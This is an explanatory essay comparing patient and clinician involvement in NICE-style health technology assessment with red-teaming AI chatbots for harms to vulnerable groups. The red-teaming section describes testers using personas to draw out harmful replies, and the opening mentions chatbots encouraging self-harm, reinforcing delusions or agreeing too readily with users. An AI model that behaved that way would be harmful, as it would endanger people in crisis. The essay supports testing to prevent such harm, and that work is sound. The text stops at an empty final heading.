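# Patient and expert involvement in health technology assessment as a model for red-teaming AI for harms to vulnerable groups

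## What do patient involvement and AI red-teaming consist of?

Health technology assessment (HTA) is a structured, usually public review of what a treatment, device or test does and whether a health system should provide it or pay for it. Many of the public bodies that run these reviews give patients, carers and clinicians a defined role. AI red-teaming is a newer practice in which people try to make an AI model behave badly so that its developer can find and fix the faults. Some developers now ask psychiatrists, charities and people with first-hand experience of mental illness or disability to help, because some faults mainly harm people with these conditions. For example, a chatbot may encourage self-harm or reinforce a delusion.

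### Health technology assessment

Health technology assessment (HTA) grew out of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which published its first report on the subject in 1976 (O'Rourke, Oortwijn and Schuller, *The new definition of health technology assessment*, 2020). Denmark and Sweden founded national organisations for it in the 1980s. INAHTA, an international network of HTA agencies, now has 54 members in 33 countries, and their work supports decisions that affect more than a billion people.

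O'Rourke and two colleagues wrote for a task group that set out to agree on one definition of HTA for the whole field. The group defined it as "a multidisciplinary process that uses explicit methods" to establish a health technology's value, in order to inform decisions. A health technology can be a drug, a vaccine, a surgical procedure or a screening programme. Its value includes clinical effectiveness, safety and cost, as well as ethical questions and the consequences for relatives and carers. The word "value" drew widely divergent opinions in a consultation with 172 responses, and the agreed text includes a note that the overall value may vary with the perspective taken.

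A recent example of the process is Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer in which the tumour cells carry low levels of the protein HER2. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assessed it for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. In trials the drug lengthened survival by about seven months compared with standard chemotherapy. NICE's *Committee discussion* records comments from stakeholders that many people with the disease are of working age and look after young children or older relatives. The committee accepted that the disease can profoundly affect quality of life and that patients would welcome a new treatment. NICE still refused the drug in 2024. It said the manufacturers, Daiichi Sankyo and AstraZeneca, had not offered a price at which the drug would be cost-effective. In September 2026 NICE reversed the decision, which made the drug available to around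 1,000 patients. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) links the reversal to NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold and to a new way of scoring quality of life that tends to favour life-extending drugs.

The Secretary of State directs NICE to appraise particular technologies, often because access varies across the country or because doctors and funders are unsure of a treatment's worth. An independent committee then prepares the recommendation. If the committee recommends a treatment, the NHS has a legal duty to fund it, normally within three months, and patients have a right to it if their doctor thinks it suitable, according to NICE's *What is technology appraisal guidance?* The manufacturer can still refuse to lower its price, which is how the Enhertu negotiations could fail. Scotland decides separately, and women there had been able to get the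 drug since 2023.

The scope of these reviews has narrowed over time. Facey (2019), in *As health technology assessment evolves so must its approach to patient involvement*, describes how early assessments could take several years and included research into patients' lives. In the 2000s governments wanted quick verdicts on newly licensed medicines. Companies began to submit the clinical and economic evidence themselves, agency staff checked it, and the committee covered everything else in its discussion. Facey therefore separates two meanings of "patient involvement". Patients can take part in the process, or researchers can study patients' experiences and preferences and submit the results as evidence. An agency may do one without the other, and taking part is more like testing an AI model in person.

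### Participatory design

The idea that people should help shape technology that will affect them also developed separately in the workplace. In participatory design, a system's future users work on it alongside professional designers. Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, traces this practice to 1970, when computer scientists and off-duty workers in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories studied the effects of automation with state and union support. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard's work with the Iron and Metalworkers Union led to a national agreement that gave unions rights in decisions about new workplace technology.

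*Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) describes a Swedish locomotive repair shop where union members first objected to how many minutes a computerised planning system allotted to each task. After working through the dispute with researchers, they concluded that the real problem was the system's assumptions that skilled work could be broken down into unskilled work and that planning belonged to management alone. The union then ran its own investigation and found that problems in the organisation of materials and jobs were delaying production. Asking the workers only about the time allowances would not have revealed these problems.

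In UTOPIA, a later project with newspaper graphics workers, interviews and written specifications worked badly because much of what a skilled worker knows is tacit, such as what makes a page look right. The researchers made more progress with role-play and mock-ups that workers could handle.

The Scandinavian projects extended to hospitals, though mainly as workplaces. Patient involvement drew more on debates about citizens' part in public policy, and health researchers have gradually come to treat patients as partners in designing studies. In *Guidance for patient involvement in HTA*, Hunter, Facey and colleagues (2018) argue that patients have a democratic right to take part in decisions that affect them, and that they have information about daily life with a condition that is not available elsewhere. The justification for involving workers is much the same, and the metalworkers could have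 made both arguments about the shop floor. Participatory evaluation applies this idea to judging a product, so the people affected help decide what evaluators measure, how they measure it and what counts as harm.

### Arnstein's ladder

"Involvement" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. The usual tool for telling these apart is an eight-rung ladder that Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, published in 1969 after seeing how federal urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes dealt with poor residents. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to win residents over or correct them. Arnstein grouped the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. On these rungs, residents hear about a plan, give their opinion of it, or get a few seats on a board that others control. Partnership, delegated power and citizen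 control are the top three rungs, and the only ones on which residents gain power.

In HTA, an agency's place on the ladder depends on what happens when participants disagree with the organisers. An agency that consults patients may read their objections and proceed as planned, while one that shares power has to win their agreement or at least outvote them. HTA committees can be hard to place. A NICE committee has at least two lay members with full votes, which looks like partnership, but a few votes in a larger body are also close to what Arnstein meant by placation. Facey does not think HTA should aim for the top of the ladder, because it sets priorities for a limited budget and the parties have conflicting interests.

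Arnstein's ladder mainly measures control. Kuhn and Winograd report that at a 1994 conference, Tom Erickson of Apple proposed grading users' participation on four dimensions: how directly they deal with the designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they may consider, and how much control they have over decisions. A patient who advises a team every week for a year without a vote ranks low on Arnstein's ladder but high on Erickson's scales for directness and duration. That patient may well teach the team more than a voting member who attends one meeting.

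### Red-teaming

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) defines red-teaming broadly as acting as an attacker and searching a system, step by step, for weaknesses in its safety or security. The American military coined the term for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War. Computer security specialists then adopted the term for teams that try to break into an organisation's systems before criminals do.

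The meaning of red-teaming has widened with generative AI. Red-teamers may still attack a model's security, but they also try to get it to give hateful, dangerous or false answers, often by playing a character. Some characters are malicious, but others are innocent, such as Gillespie and colleagues' example of a user with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. In that case, the tester is looking for an answer that might be harmless to most people but dangerous to this user. Much of the testing on behalf of vulnerable groups is of this kind, and the military analogy fits it rather badly because the character is not an enemy.

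Unlike red-teaming, a benchmark uses a fixed set of questions and a fixed rule for scoring the answers. It yields a failure rate that is comparable across models, but only for the failures its designers thought to ask about. A red-teamer adapts to what the model does and may find a failure that nobody had listed. Such a finding proves that the failure can happen but gives little idea of how often it will happen in ordinary use.

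Rating outputs is a separate task from eliciting them, since a rater judges how harmful a given answer is without having to look for it. One person may do both, as in an early project at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where crowdworkers provoked the model and then rated its replies. Pressing the thumbs-down button in a chatbot is not, strictly speaking, red-teaming, because the users who press it need not have been trying to provoke anything. Gillespie and colleagues note, however, that such feedback does reveal outputs the company had not foreseen.

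People still disagree about what counts as red-teaming and how useful it is. Some regard it as the surest safeguard available, while others dismiss it as "security theater". Gillespie and colleagues are more troubled by how the harms to test for are chosen in the first place. Red-teamers have had to devise their own lists of harms, and companies seldom explain how they decide what to include.

### Four roles

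Writing on both practices tends to merge four kinds of participant under words such as "expert" or "patient".

| Role | What the person brings | Example in HTA | Example in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Professional knowledge of a condition or a harm | An oncologist who explains current treatment | A psychiatrist who judges replies to a suicidal user |
| Person with lived experience | First-hand knowledge of a condition, disability or form of discrimination | A woman with advanced breast cancer | Someone who has had psychotic episodes |
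| Advocate | Knowledge of many people's situations, and the task of speaking for them | A cancer charity | A disability rights organisation |
| Lay member | A general view from outside the professions, and a part in the decision | A public member of an appraisal committee | A member of the public on a panel that helps to decide whether to release a model |

One person can fill more than one role. A psychiatrist may have lived through depression, and an advocate may or may not have the condition. But each role gives a different reason to listen. Patients know their own case closely but have no mandate to speak for others, while advocates know many cases secondhand and can also apply pressure from outside. During the Enhertu dispute, Breast Cancer Now, the charity that published *We respond to NICE guidance to not recommend Enhertu*, ran a petition with hundreds of thousands of supporters,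 which is different from giving evidence to a committee.

The term "patient expert" has two meanings. Hunter and colleagues reserve it for patients with technical knowledge of medical research or regulation. NICE applies it to any patient, carer or advocate who gives evidence to a committee about living with a condition or using a treatment. This wider sense is more useful for comparing patient involvement with AI red-teaming.

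Opinions differ on whether such people should also vote. Staley and Doherty (2016) set out the argument against, which is that patients with the condition under review have a vested interest in the result, and committees exclude the manufacturer's representatives for the same reason. On this view, patients have a right to be heard, but lay members with no personal stake in the topic should vote instead. Hunter and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that agencies give patient experts seats on committees with full voting rights. NICE does something similar for diagnostic tests, where a patient or carer who knows the condition or the technology joins the committee for that topic and votes. The comparison with manufacturers seems weak in that a company profits from selling a poor drug and a patient who takes it does not. It is stronger in that neither bears the loss when funding a drug takes money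 away from other patients' care.

### What makes a group vulnerable

People use "vulnerable group" in two senses, which lead to different tests. In the older sense it names a fixed class, as in the American federal rules on medical research, which give extra protection to children, prisoners and pregnant women. Such a list is easy to apply, but it treats everyone in a class as alike and labels competent adults who may not want the label. In 2009 the bioethicist Florencia Luna argued for thinking of vulnerability as layers that a person can gain or lose as circumstances change. In Luna's example, being a woman becomes a vulnerability in a country that denies women reproductive rights, but is not one in itself.

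The way people use chatbots lends some support to the situational view. Someone with no psychiatric history may turn to a chatbot in the week after a bereavement, or during a first manic episode, before any diagnosis. A developer that recruits testers by diagnosis could miss both situations.

Yet some harms do depend on group membership. A model that demeans disabled people does so whatever their circumstances at the time. Gillespie and colleagues also note that social media platforms which first relied on their own employees to judge content often underestimated the harms that women and marginalised racial and ethnic groups faced. And if anyone can be vulnerable, a company could argue that any group of testers is adequate.

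It helps to define a vulnerable group in relation to a particular model behaviour, as the people whom that behaviour is more likely to harm, or harms more severely, than others. Who belongs to the group therefore depends on the behaviour being tested. For example, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user may be dangerous for a person with emerging delusions but only annoying for someone recovering from an eating disorder, who is at greater risk from advice about calories.

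### Why compare them

Both practices ask a small number of people to judge a product on incomplete evidence before most people use it. Facey notes that faster licensing and treatments for rare diseases leave appraisal committees with little clinical data, and a red team can try only a small fraction of the conversations a released model will have. The harm from a wrong judgement falls mostly on people who had no part in it, such as a patient who goes without a drug that would have helped or a user in crisis who gets a dangerous reply. HTA bodies have spent more than two decades working out what to ask of the people they involve and how much say to give them, questions that AI developers have only recently begun to face.

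## How do patients and clinicians take part in a health technology assessment?

Patients and clinicians can comment on a NICE appraisal from the time its question is first drafted through to any appeal against its recommendations. NICE (2022) describes the procedure in a manual last updated in March 2026. The most common procedure covers a single new medicine. Devices, tests and software follow a similar route but usually need more experts, sometimes including engineers and software specialists.

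### Scoping

An appraisal starts with the scope, a document that defines which patients it covers, which existing treatments the drug will be compared with and which outcomes count. NICE staff draft it after searching the literature and asking the company for information. They also list the stakeholders, the organisations that may take part. A patient organisation qualifies if it works nationally and represents patients in general or those the drug might help. If a disease has no national group, NICE can accept an international one. NICE also looks for organisations that represent particular ethnic groups, disabled people, and people with mental health problems or a learning disability.

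Stakeholders normally have 28 days to comment on the draft scope, and NICE asks them who else it should consult. If the disease is new to NICE or much of the draft is unsettled, staff may hold a workshop, usually online, with companies, clinicians and patient groups. NICE publishes the draft scope, the stakeholder list and the final scope. Stakeholders only advise at this stage, and NICE approves the final scope internally.

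The scope is hard to change later. NICE will not consider changes to it when the company meets NICE to discuss the evidence it plans to submit. If patients most want relief from fatigue and the scope omits it, the company has little reason to supply data on fatigue. In a progress report to its board, NICE (2025) lists complaints from lay members on its various committees, including that review protocols had missed outcomes important to patients and that nobody had involved patients in scoping.

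### Written submissions

NICE next invites the company and the other stakeholders to submit evidence, once they have signed a confidentiality agreement. *Developing the guidance*, the chapter of NICE's manual on this stage, gives them all 56 days. An independent academic group then checks the company's trial results and cost calculations, and also receives the other submissions. NICE may send this group's report to stakeholders for 28 days of comment if it expects their comments to settle open questions before the committee meets.

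Patient organisations respond to NICE on a standard form, the *Patient Organisation Submission*, in no more than ten pages. The questions cover life with the condition, the experience of carers, current NHS treatment, the advantages and disadvantages of the new drug, and any groups who might benefit more or less than others. They also cover how the organisation gathered the experiences it describes. An organisation may leave questions unanswered, but it must declare any money received in the past 12 months from the drug's manufacturer or makers of competing treatments. The form ends with space for up to five key messages.

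NICE wants to hear about differences of opinion among patients, and about trials that did not measure something patients care about. Patients can therefore criticise the research as well as describe the illness. Professional bodies make their own submissions on matters such as how results in ordinary clinics may differ from those in trials, and what training staff would need.

NICE assigns an adviser to each appraisal to support patients and their organisations. Organisations can also ask staff to read a draft submission, according to NICE's *Contributing to the development of our guidelines*. In 2024/25 NICE ran nine induction sessions for 67 people and organisations taking part in medicines appraisals. *Expertise, experience, and excellence* (Norburn and Thomas, 2020), written by two NICE employees, reports that a patient organisation told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that it was unclear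 what NICE wanted. NICE revised its submission form in response. In 2016 surveys, respondents found the key messages especially useful, but patient organisations still had trouble finding evidence to include.

Small organisations have the most difficulty. *Strengthening the patient voice in NICE's decision-making* (2025) draws on 11 survey responses from members of the Specialised Healthcare Alliance, a coalition of groups concerned with rare and complex conditions, and on interviews with six patient groups. The sample is too small to show how common a problem is, but the accounts are specific. Members found that the advisers answered requests quickly, but newcomers often did not know they could ask for help or a later deadline. One group learned only after the deadline what kinds of information it could have included. One patient expert withdrew from a committee meeting in frustration at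 the paperwork.

### Choosing and paying the experts

Stakeholders also nominate individuals to speak to the committee, and NICE chooses among them. It usually picks up to two patient experts and two clinical experts, but can pick more. For the patient experts, it looks for one person who has the condition and ideally has used the drug, and one member of a patient, carer or professional organisation, who can say how typical the first person's detailed account is. NICE found and supported 119 patient experts in 2024/25.

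Clinical experts must be in active practice, mainly in the NHS, and normally cannot hold a post with the manufacturer or a competitor. Patient organisations can nominate clinicians as well as patients. All experts speak as individuals, even if an organisation nominated them. They must let NICE publish their names and be willing to discuss the condition in front of the public and the press, which is a lot to ask of someone with a stigmatised illness. Each expert writes a statement or endorses their nominating organisation's submission.

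NICE's *Payments and expenses* gives two rates for lay people. Those who help make a decision receive £150 for a meeting of up to four hours and £300 for a longer one, while those who only give testimony receive half as much. NICE's *Non-Staff Reimbursement Policy* (2024) gives the example of a patient expert with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, who would receive £75 for a two-and-a-half-hour meeting, including the time spent reading the papers and answering emails. If the papers took a further eight hours, the rate would be about £7 an hour, well below the UK minimum wage. By comparison, when a general practitioner sits on a committee, NICE will pay the practice up to £1,000 a day for a replacement doctor.

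NICE covers travel, sign-language interpreters, support workers and replacement care for a relative. It still offers the fee if it cancels a meeting with a week's notice or less. However, the fee counts as income when the state calculates benefits, so some disabled people may have to refuse it or claim less. All the patient groups that the Specialised Healthcare Alliance interviewed thought the payment to organisations was too small for the work, and one called it "a drop in the ocean".

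### The committee meeting

The standing committee has members from the NHS, universities, life sciences companies and regulation, as well as lay members. NICE advertises the posts and appoints members for an initial three years. Two or three members form a lead team for each drug. One of them, the lay lead, is responsible for the patient and carer evidence and helps present the topic to the rest of the committee. NICE introduced this role in a 2008 pilot so that someone would present the patient evidence, as was already done for the clinical and economic evidence.

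Most meetings take place online. The first part is normally open to the public, and more than 40 people may be present. Everyone taking part in the discussion declares their interests, and the lead team introduces the evidence. The patient and clinical experts then answer questions and may ask their own, but they do not usually give a presentation. NICE's *Sharing your experiences* advises patients to be factual and precise, for example about how severe their pain was and how long it lasted. Two company representatives answer questions and correct factual errors, and the academic group explains its report. A patient can ask in advance to tell the committee something sensitive in private.

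In the second, closed part, the committee considers commercial secrets and agrees its recommendation. The chair may keep some experts or company representatives for the confidential discussion, but they must leave before the committee decides. NICE staff stay but take no part in the decision. Experts see most of the confidential evidence but not the secret price agreements. In April 2026, NICE (2026) began using a higher threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a unit equal to one year in full health. Where discounts are secret, NICE may announce only whether a drug's cost per quality-adjusted life year is above or below the threshold. Patient experts may therefore leave the meeting without knowing that cost, even though the decision depends on it.

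The committee normally decides by consensus, and the minutes record when it holds a vote. A lay member therefore influences the decision mostly by being able to withhold agreement. Stakeholders usually learn the outcome within seven days. NICE publishes draft minutes within 28 days, with the experts' names and declared interests, and the guidance later explains how the committee interpreted the evidence.

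A patient's experience of the meeting depends heavily on the chair. Most of the members the Specialised Healthcare Alliance spoke to praised chairs who took time before the meeting to brief the patient and make sure they were comfortable. But one group's drug was the fifth of six topics on a day that was running late, and in another case a committee member cut off a patient representative, which led to a formal complaint. People who had lost relatives to the disease found the discussion of cost hard to sit through. NICE reports that 85 per cent of 60 patient experts rated their overall experience good or excellent in 2024/25, down from 91 per cent of 47 the year before. The figure for lay members fell from 95 to 79 per cent, but with only about 20 lay respondents each year, that is a difference of three or four people.

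Some appraisals have no such meeting. If a drug resembles one that NICE already recommends, or the decision seems low-risk, a few committee members can make the decision and consult experts only on specific questions. Even if the case then goes to the full committee, NICE does not normally invite patient experts. This saves time, and patients may have little to add about a drug that closely resembles an existing one. But two drugs with the same clinical effect can still differ in ways that patients notice, such as how often they must go to hospital for an infusion.

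### Vedolizumab for ulcerative colitis

An older appraisal, of the ulcerative colitis drug vedolizumab, shows how testimony can reach the published reasons. Ulcerative colitis inflames the large bowel, and surgeons may have to remove the bowel when drugs fail. Norburn and Thomas recount that two patient experts with the disease described to the NICE committee being unable to work, having to stay at home and often needing hospital treatment. The patient experts also explained how the disease affects young people who are trying to study, find a job or meet a partner.

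The experts' evidence on surgery was probably their most informative. They accepted that they were likely to need an operation at some point, but wanted to delay it because it was risky, might affect their fertility and could not be reversed. An outsider might have thought that removing the diseased organ was a fairly good result. The published guidance records these concerns and the committee's conclusion that a drug able to improve the disease or bring it into remission "would have a major effect on quality of life". It adds that avoiding surgery was important to people with the condition. NICE recommended vedolizumab in 2015, subject to a discount from the manufacturer.

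A reader can trace the point from the patients' words to the committee's reasoning, but cannot tell how far it affected the recommendation. Norburn and Thomas also chose the case as a good example of NICE's own work. Many organisations get less information than this. Members of the Specialised Healthcare Alliance said that when a drug is approved they learn nothing about the part their evidence played, and one compared the process to a "black hole". They asked for a single paragraph about this in the final document. For very rare diseases, NICE has developed letters, based on a Canadian agency's practice, to tell patient organisations where their submission had an impact or revealed something new.

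### Why patients testify and lay members vote

NICE's rules on interests are more complicated than the usual explanation for keeping patient experts out of the decision, which is that they have a stake in it. NICE (2018), in a policy revised in November 2025, states that having the disease, or a relative with it, is not an interest and does not need to be declared. A lay member with the condition can therefore vote on a drug for it. A financial stake, a senior post in an organisation that has taken a position, or a published opinion on the matter under review may count against a member.

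Lay members and patient experts differ mainly in how NICE selects them and what it wants from them. NICE recruits lay members through open competition to judge many drugs for many diseases over several years, so they have to weigh one group's needs against those of others who depend on the same budget. It recruits patient experts for their knowledge of a single topic, and they are often nominated by an organisation that is campaigning for the drug. If those nominees voted, patients with other diseases could fairly object that nobody had voted on their behalf.

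Because witnesses don't take part in the decision, NICE can also hear from people it would otherwise have to exclude. A committee member with a direct financial interest in the drug must usually leave the meeting. A witness with the same interest may still speak if the committee's work would suffer badly without the testimony. This can happen in a small specialty where almost every expert has worked with the manufacturer. Witnesses declare their own interests and those of the organisation that nominated them, including company funding. Some critics want stricter rules for patient experts. NICE replies that these experts "are not decision makers" and that restricting them more than the drug companies, which also attend, would be disproportionate.

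The drawback is that patient experts are absent when the committee discusses what their evidence means. If a member misremembers or discounts it, only the lay lead and the other members can object. NICE has made exceptions to this separation, giving a patient or carer a vote on committees that assess diagnostic tests.

### Draft guidance and consultation

If the committee approves a drug on the terms the company asked for, NICE normally goes straight to a final draft. It consults on a first draft mainly when the committee has rejected the drug, restricted it to fewer patients than the company and experts proposed, or wants more research. Patients therefore get a second chance to comment when they are most likely to object. A patient group with doubts about an approved drug, for instance over its side effects, does not get this chance.

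NICE sends the draft to stakeholders, usually within 21 days of the meeting, and publishes it with the committee papers so that anyone can respond. Stakeholders have 28 days to comment. NICE asks whether the committee has considered all the evidence and interpreted it reasonably, whether its recommendations are sound, and whether it has overlooked any equality issue. NICE does not accept new evidence at this point without prior agreement. The committee members receive every stakeholder's comments in full and usually meet again, partly in public, to discuss them. The chair may invite some of the experts back. When NICE issues the final draft, it sends stakeholders the comments with its replies.

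The company can also change the outcome by lowering its price. If the committee rejects a drug at the first meeting, NICE may tell the company which assumptions the committee preferred and let it make a new offer before any draft appears. The chair can then decide on the committee's behalf whether the lower price is likely to be enough, which may make a second meeting unnecessary. Patients take no part in these negotiations, even though the price may be the only remaining obstacle, as with Enhertu.

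### Appeal

After the final draft, the organisations that NICE invited to submit evidence, including patient and professional bodies and the company, may appeal. The regulations that govern NICE, in the part headed *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*, allow an appeal on the ground that NICE acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable in light of the evidence. NICE's *Making an appeal* states that an appeal is not a rehearing. A patient group that thinks the committee gave its testimony too little weight would therefore have to show that the process was unfair or the conclusion unreasonable.

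A senior NICE board member first checks whether the appeal falls within the permitted grounds. According to NICE's *Technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*, a panel of people approved by the Secretary of State then considers it in writing or at a hearing. The page lists seven hearings between September 2025 and March 2026, all by video call. The panel includes a lay member, whom NICE pays at the rate for decision makers.

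Organisations have 15 working days to appeal. Since June 2025, if NICE intends to approve the drug, they must also give notice within the first five. NICE's *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* explains that this lets NICE publish positive guidance two weeks sooner. Three of the four patient groups that responded to the consultation opposed the change, mostly because five days is a short time to decide. A small charity may need to consult its trustees or members first. NICE went ahead and noted that giving notice does not commit anyone to appeal. The change probably affects few cases. Between March 2019 and March 2024, NICE published 416 pieces of guidance and received appeals on 30 drafts, only seven of which did not reject the drug.

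### Germany, Scotland and the European Union

Germany's Federal Joint Committee decides which treatments the statutory health insurers must cover. Its plenary has 13 voting members: five from the insurers, five from organisations of doctors, dentists and hospitals, and three impartial members. Under the German Social Code, recognised patient organisations send representatives who may speak and propose motions but not vote. Unlike NICE's patient experts, they may stay in the room while the committee decides, so they can correct a misreading of their evidence before it affects the result. They can also ask the committee to assess a treatment. But it is hard to justify denying them a vote on the grounds that they have a stake in the decisions, because insurers, doctors, dentists and hospitals have large financial stakes and their organisations hold ten of the 13 votes.

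If the Scottish Medicines Consortium, which advises the NHS in Scotland, gives an unfavourable first review to a medicine for a very rare disease or for the end of life, the company can request a Patient and Clinician Engagement meeting. At the meeting, patient groups and clinicians discuss what the medicine might offer that the standard analysis has missed, and agree a joint statement for the deciding committee. This lets them set out their own account, whereas at NICE the committee's questions largely determine what patients talk about. However, a consensus statement may hide disagreements between patients and clinicians. One member of the Specialised Healthcare Alliance thought the Scottish meetings gave patient groups more active support, because NICE's advisers seemed anxious not to steer what groups submit.

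The EU's joint clinical assessments began in January 2025 with new cancer medicines and advanced therapies such as gene therapy. National agencies jointly assess how well a medicine works compared with existing treatments, while each country still judges value for money and decides whether its health system should pay. Patients and clinical experts comment on the scope and the draft report. Joint assessment could spare patient organisations from answering the same questions in many countries. During earlier trials of joint work, EUnetHTA's *Questionnaire for patient input for the medical device Evoke Spinal Cord Stimulation* asked for one consolidated response per organisation, and the network could in some cases pass that response on to national agencies.

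The agencies have little time, because they must finish their report within 30 days of the medicine's licence. The EU regulation is also stricter than NICE about conflicts of interest. It bars patients and experts who have industry interests that could affect their independence or impartiality, whereas NICE often lets people take part if they declare their interests. For a rare cancer, the few specialists may all have worked on the manufacturer's trials and the only patient group may depend on the manufacturer's grants, so a strict reading of the regulation could leave the assessors with almost nobody to consult.

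## Does patient involvement change what assessors learn and decide?

An assessment body can learn something new from patients and still reach the decision it would have reached without them. Research on clinical trials and drug safety, much of it from outside HTA, gives good reason to think that patients notice things professionals miss. Hardly any studies have compared decisions made with and without patients, so it is much harder to show that involving them changes what committees recommend.

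### What professionals had missed

Since the early 1990s, an international group called OMERACT has tried to get researchers to measure the same outcomes in trials for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints. Its original list included pain, swollen joints, disability and blood tests for inflammation, but not fatigue. In 2002 the group invited patients to its conference for the first time, and they told the researchers that fatigue was one of their main problems. By 2007 OMERACT was recommending that trials measure fatigue too. Rheumatologists must have heard many patients complain of fatigue before then, but they had not treated it as something a drug ought to improve.

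Staley and Doherty's *It's not evidence, it's insight* describes a similar case from a NICE appraisal of a psoriasis treatment. Trials often judge such treatments by how much of the affected skin clears, but the patients cared more about whether the psoriasis was visible or over their joints, where it interfered most with daily life.

Patients also report side effects differently from clinicians. Basch and colleagues (2009), in *Adverse Symptom Event Reporting by Patients vs Clinicians*, asked 163 people with lung cancer and their clinicians to rate the same symptoms, such as fatigue and nausea, at successive clinic visits. The patients reported symptoms earlier and more often. Their ratings matched their day-to-day health more closely, but the clinicians' ratings better predicted emergency visits and deaths. A drug company that collected only one set of ratings would therefore miss information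 that the other set provides.

A much larger comparison comes from the Yellow Card Scheme, through which the UK's medicines regulator collects reports of suspected side effects. The scheme opened to patients across the country in 2005. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'*, examined 26,129 reports from the next two years, about a fifth of them from patients. Patients typically listed three suspected reactions per report and professionals two. Patients also reported different drugs and reactions from professionals, and said more about how the reactions affected their lives. Professionals more often reported reactions that were life-threatening or put someone in hospital. Adding the patients' reports produced new statistical warnings of possible side effects, though such warnings need investigation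 before anyone can blame the drug.

Pelvic mesh shows what can happen when patients report a harm and nobody acts. Surgeons implanted this synthetic netting in many thousands of women to treat incontinence and prolapse, a condition in which pelvic organs slip out of place. Some developed severe, lasting pain. Baroness Cumberlege led a government-commissioned review of mesh and two medicines, *First Do No Harm* (2020), which heard from hundreds of patients and families. Many women told the review that doctors had dismissed their symptoms or put them down to age or anxiety. Cumberlege called the healthcare system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". Nobody had kept a full register of the operations, so nobody could say how many women had received mesh or how many it had injured. The women had known about the harm for years, but no institution was responsible for combining their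 complaints. Gentilini and Rana (2024), in *How are patient inputs considered in HTA?*, credit the review with giving patients a larger part in the development, regulation and adoption of new drugs in the UK.

NICE faced the same problem when it assessed mesh for vaginal wall prolapse. It collected written accounts from women who had had the operation, and some committee members noted that these showed more complications than the published studies did. NICE added a comment to its guidance as a result, according to *Evaluation of the impact of patient input in health technology assessments* (Livingstone, Verdiel and colleagues, 2021). Other members were more cautious, with one suspecting reporting bias and another describing "a consistent view from a vocal group". Their caution was reasonable, because women with complications may be more likely to respond. But the published studies could have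 undercounted complications if they stopped following patients before long-term ones appeared.

These cases show that patients can know things others do not, but not how often this happens, because people tend to write up the successes. Gentilini and Rana give a better idea of the frequency. They examined 644 points that patients and their organisations had made in writing across 15 NICE appraisals of drugs for ultra-rare diseases. Manufacturers had also raised 82 per cent of the themes, and doctors 45 per cent. The overlap partly reflects how long and thorough company submissions are. Gentilini and Rana also matched themes by searching for keywords, so a company's passing mention of school could count as covering a parent's account of why a child had to leave it.

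The new points mostly concerned access to treatment, the drug's effect on mental health and the costs that families bear. Patients raised the mental health effects in nine appraisals and the costs in seven, yet no final document credited them with either point. On paper, then, the committees made the least use of some of the information that only patients could supply. This may be partly because NICE does not count a family's travel costs or lost earnings in its standard calculation.

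### What committee members do with the information

Staley and Doherty interviewed nine of the 13 members of one NICE committee about the written statements they receive from patient organisations. One member recalled an appraisal of insulin glargine, a long-acting insulin for diabetes. It cost far more than conventional insulin and controlled blood sugar no better in trials, so the case for it looked poor. Patients then told the committee that they went to bed afraid that their blood sugar would fall too low overnight and they would not wake up, so some skipped their insulin, which left their blood sugar too high. The committee asked for a survey to find out how common this was and how much the higher blood sugar might shorten people's lives. The results convinced members that some patients would do better on glargine.

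This is probably the clearest account of patients influencing a NICE decision, although it rests on one member's memory. The patients' testimony explained why a trial might understate the benefit: people may take their insulin more reliably in a trial than at home. The survey then tested whether this applied to more than a few people.

Another member told Staley and Doherty that patients occasionally provided "an absolute lightbulb moment". More often, the statements helped members understand figures they already had. In one appraisal, patients explained that a certain gain on an eye chart meant being able to drive again and return to work. In another, the company had listed diarrhoea as a side effect and given its frequency as a percentage. A patient had stopped taking the drug for two days because the diarrhoea would otherwise have kept them from attending the meeting.

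Livingstone and colleagues, who are NICE employees, tried to measure this influence by asking committee members to rate the impact of patient input on two kinds of guidance. Highly specialised technologies guidance covers expensive treatments for ultra-rare diseases. Interventional procedures guidance covers only whether operations and similar treatments are safe and effective.

| Rated impact of patient input | Highly specialised technologies (87 responses on 10 topics) | Interventional procedures (440 responses on 26 topics) |
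|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35% |
| Very little | 8% | 25% |
| Some | 25% | 22% |
| Moderate | 54% | 14% |
| Significant | 13% | 5% |

The gap may have more to do with how NICE involves patients than with what they know. Patients attend the meetings on ultra-rare diseases and answer questions, and there is usually little published research to weigh against what they say. For procedures, NICE mainly relies on questionnaires that hospitals or charities pass on to patients. It received ten responses per procedure on average, but sometimes only one. Committee members doubted whether some respondents had had the procedure. Several members who reported no impact explained that the patients' answers agreed with the published evidence. It is reasonable to call that no impact, but the agreement may still have made the committee more confident.

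Far fewer members thought that patients had changed a recommendation. Members agreed that this had happened in 7 per cent of their answers about procedures, and that the guidance had changed in some way, often by gaining a comment, in 16 per cent. Members at the same discussion could give different answers, so these are not percentages of procedures. For the first four ultra-rare disease topics, four of 21 respondents reported a significant effect on the recommendation. The respondents were answering from memory, in some cases about two years after NICE published the guidance.

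The members' written comments give more detail on how patients had an effect. One topic was Strimvelis, a gene therapy, then available only in Milan, for children born with almost no working immune system. The committee needed to know whether treated children returned to nearly normal health. If they did, it could discount future benefits at only 1.5 per cent a year, which makes a lifelong benefit count for more. One member wrote that judging this would have been "near enough impossible" without the accounts of patients and clinicians. Families also said they would travel to Milan despite the cost and disruption, which helped the committee estimate how many would use the treatment.

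### Insight or evidence

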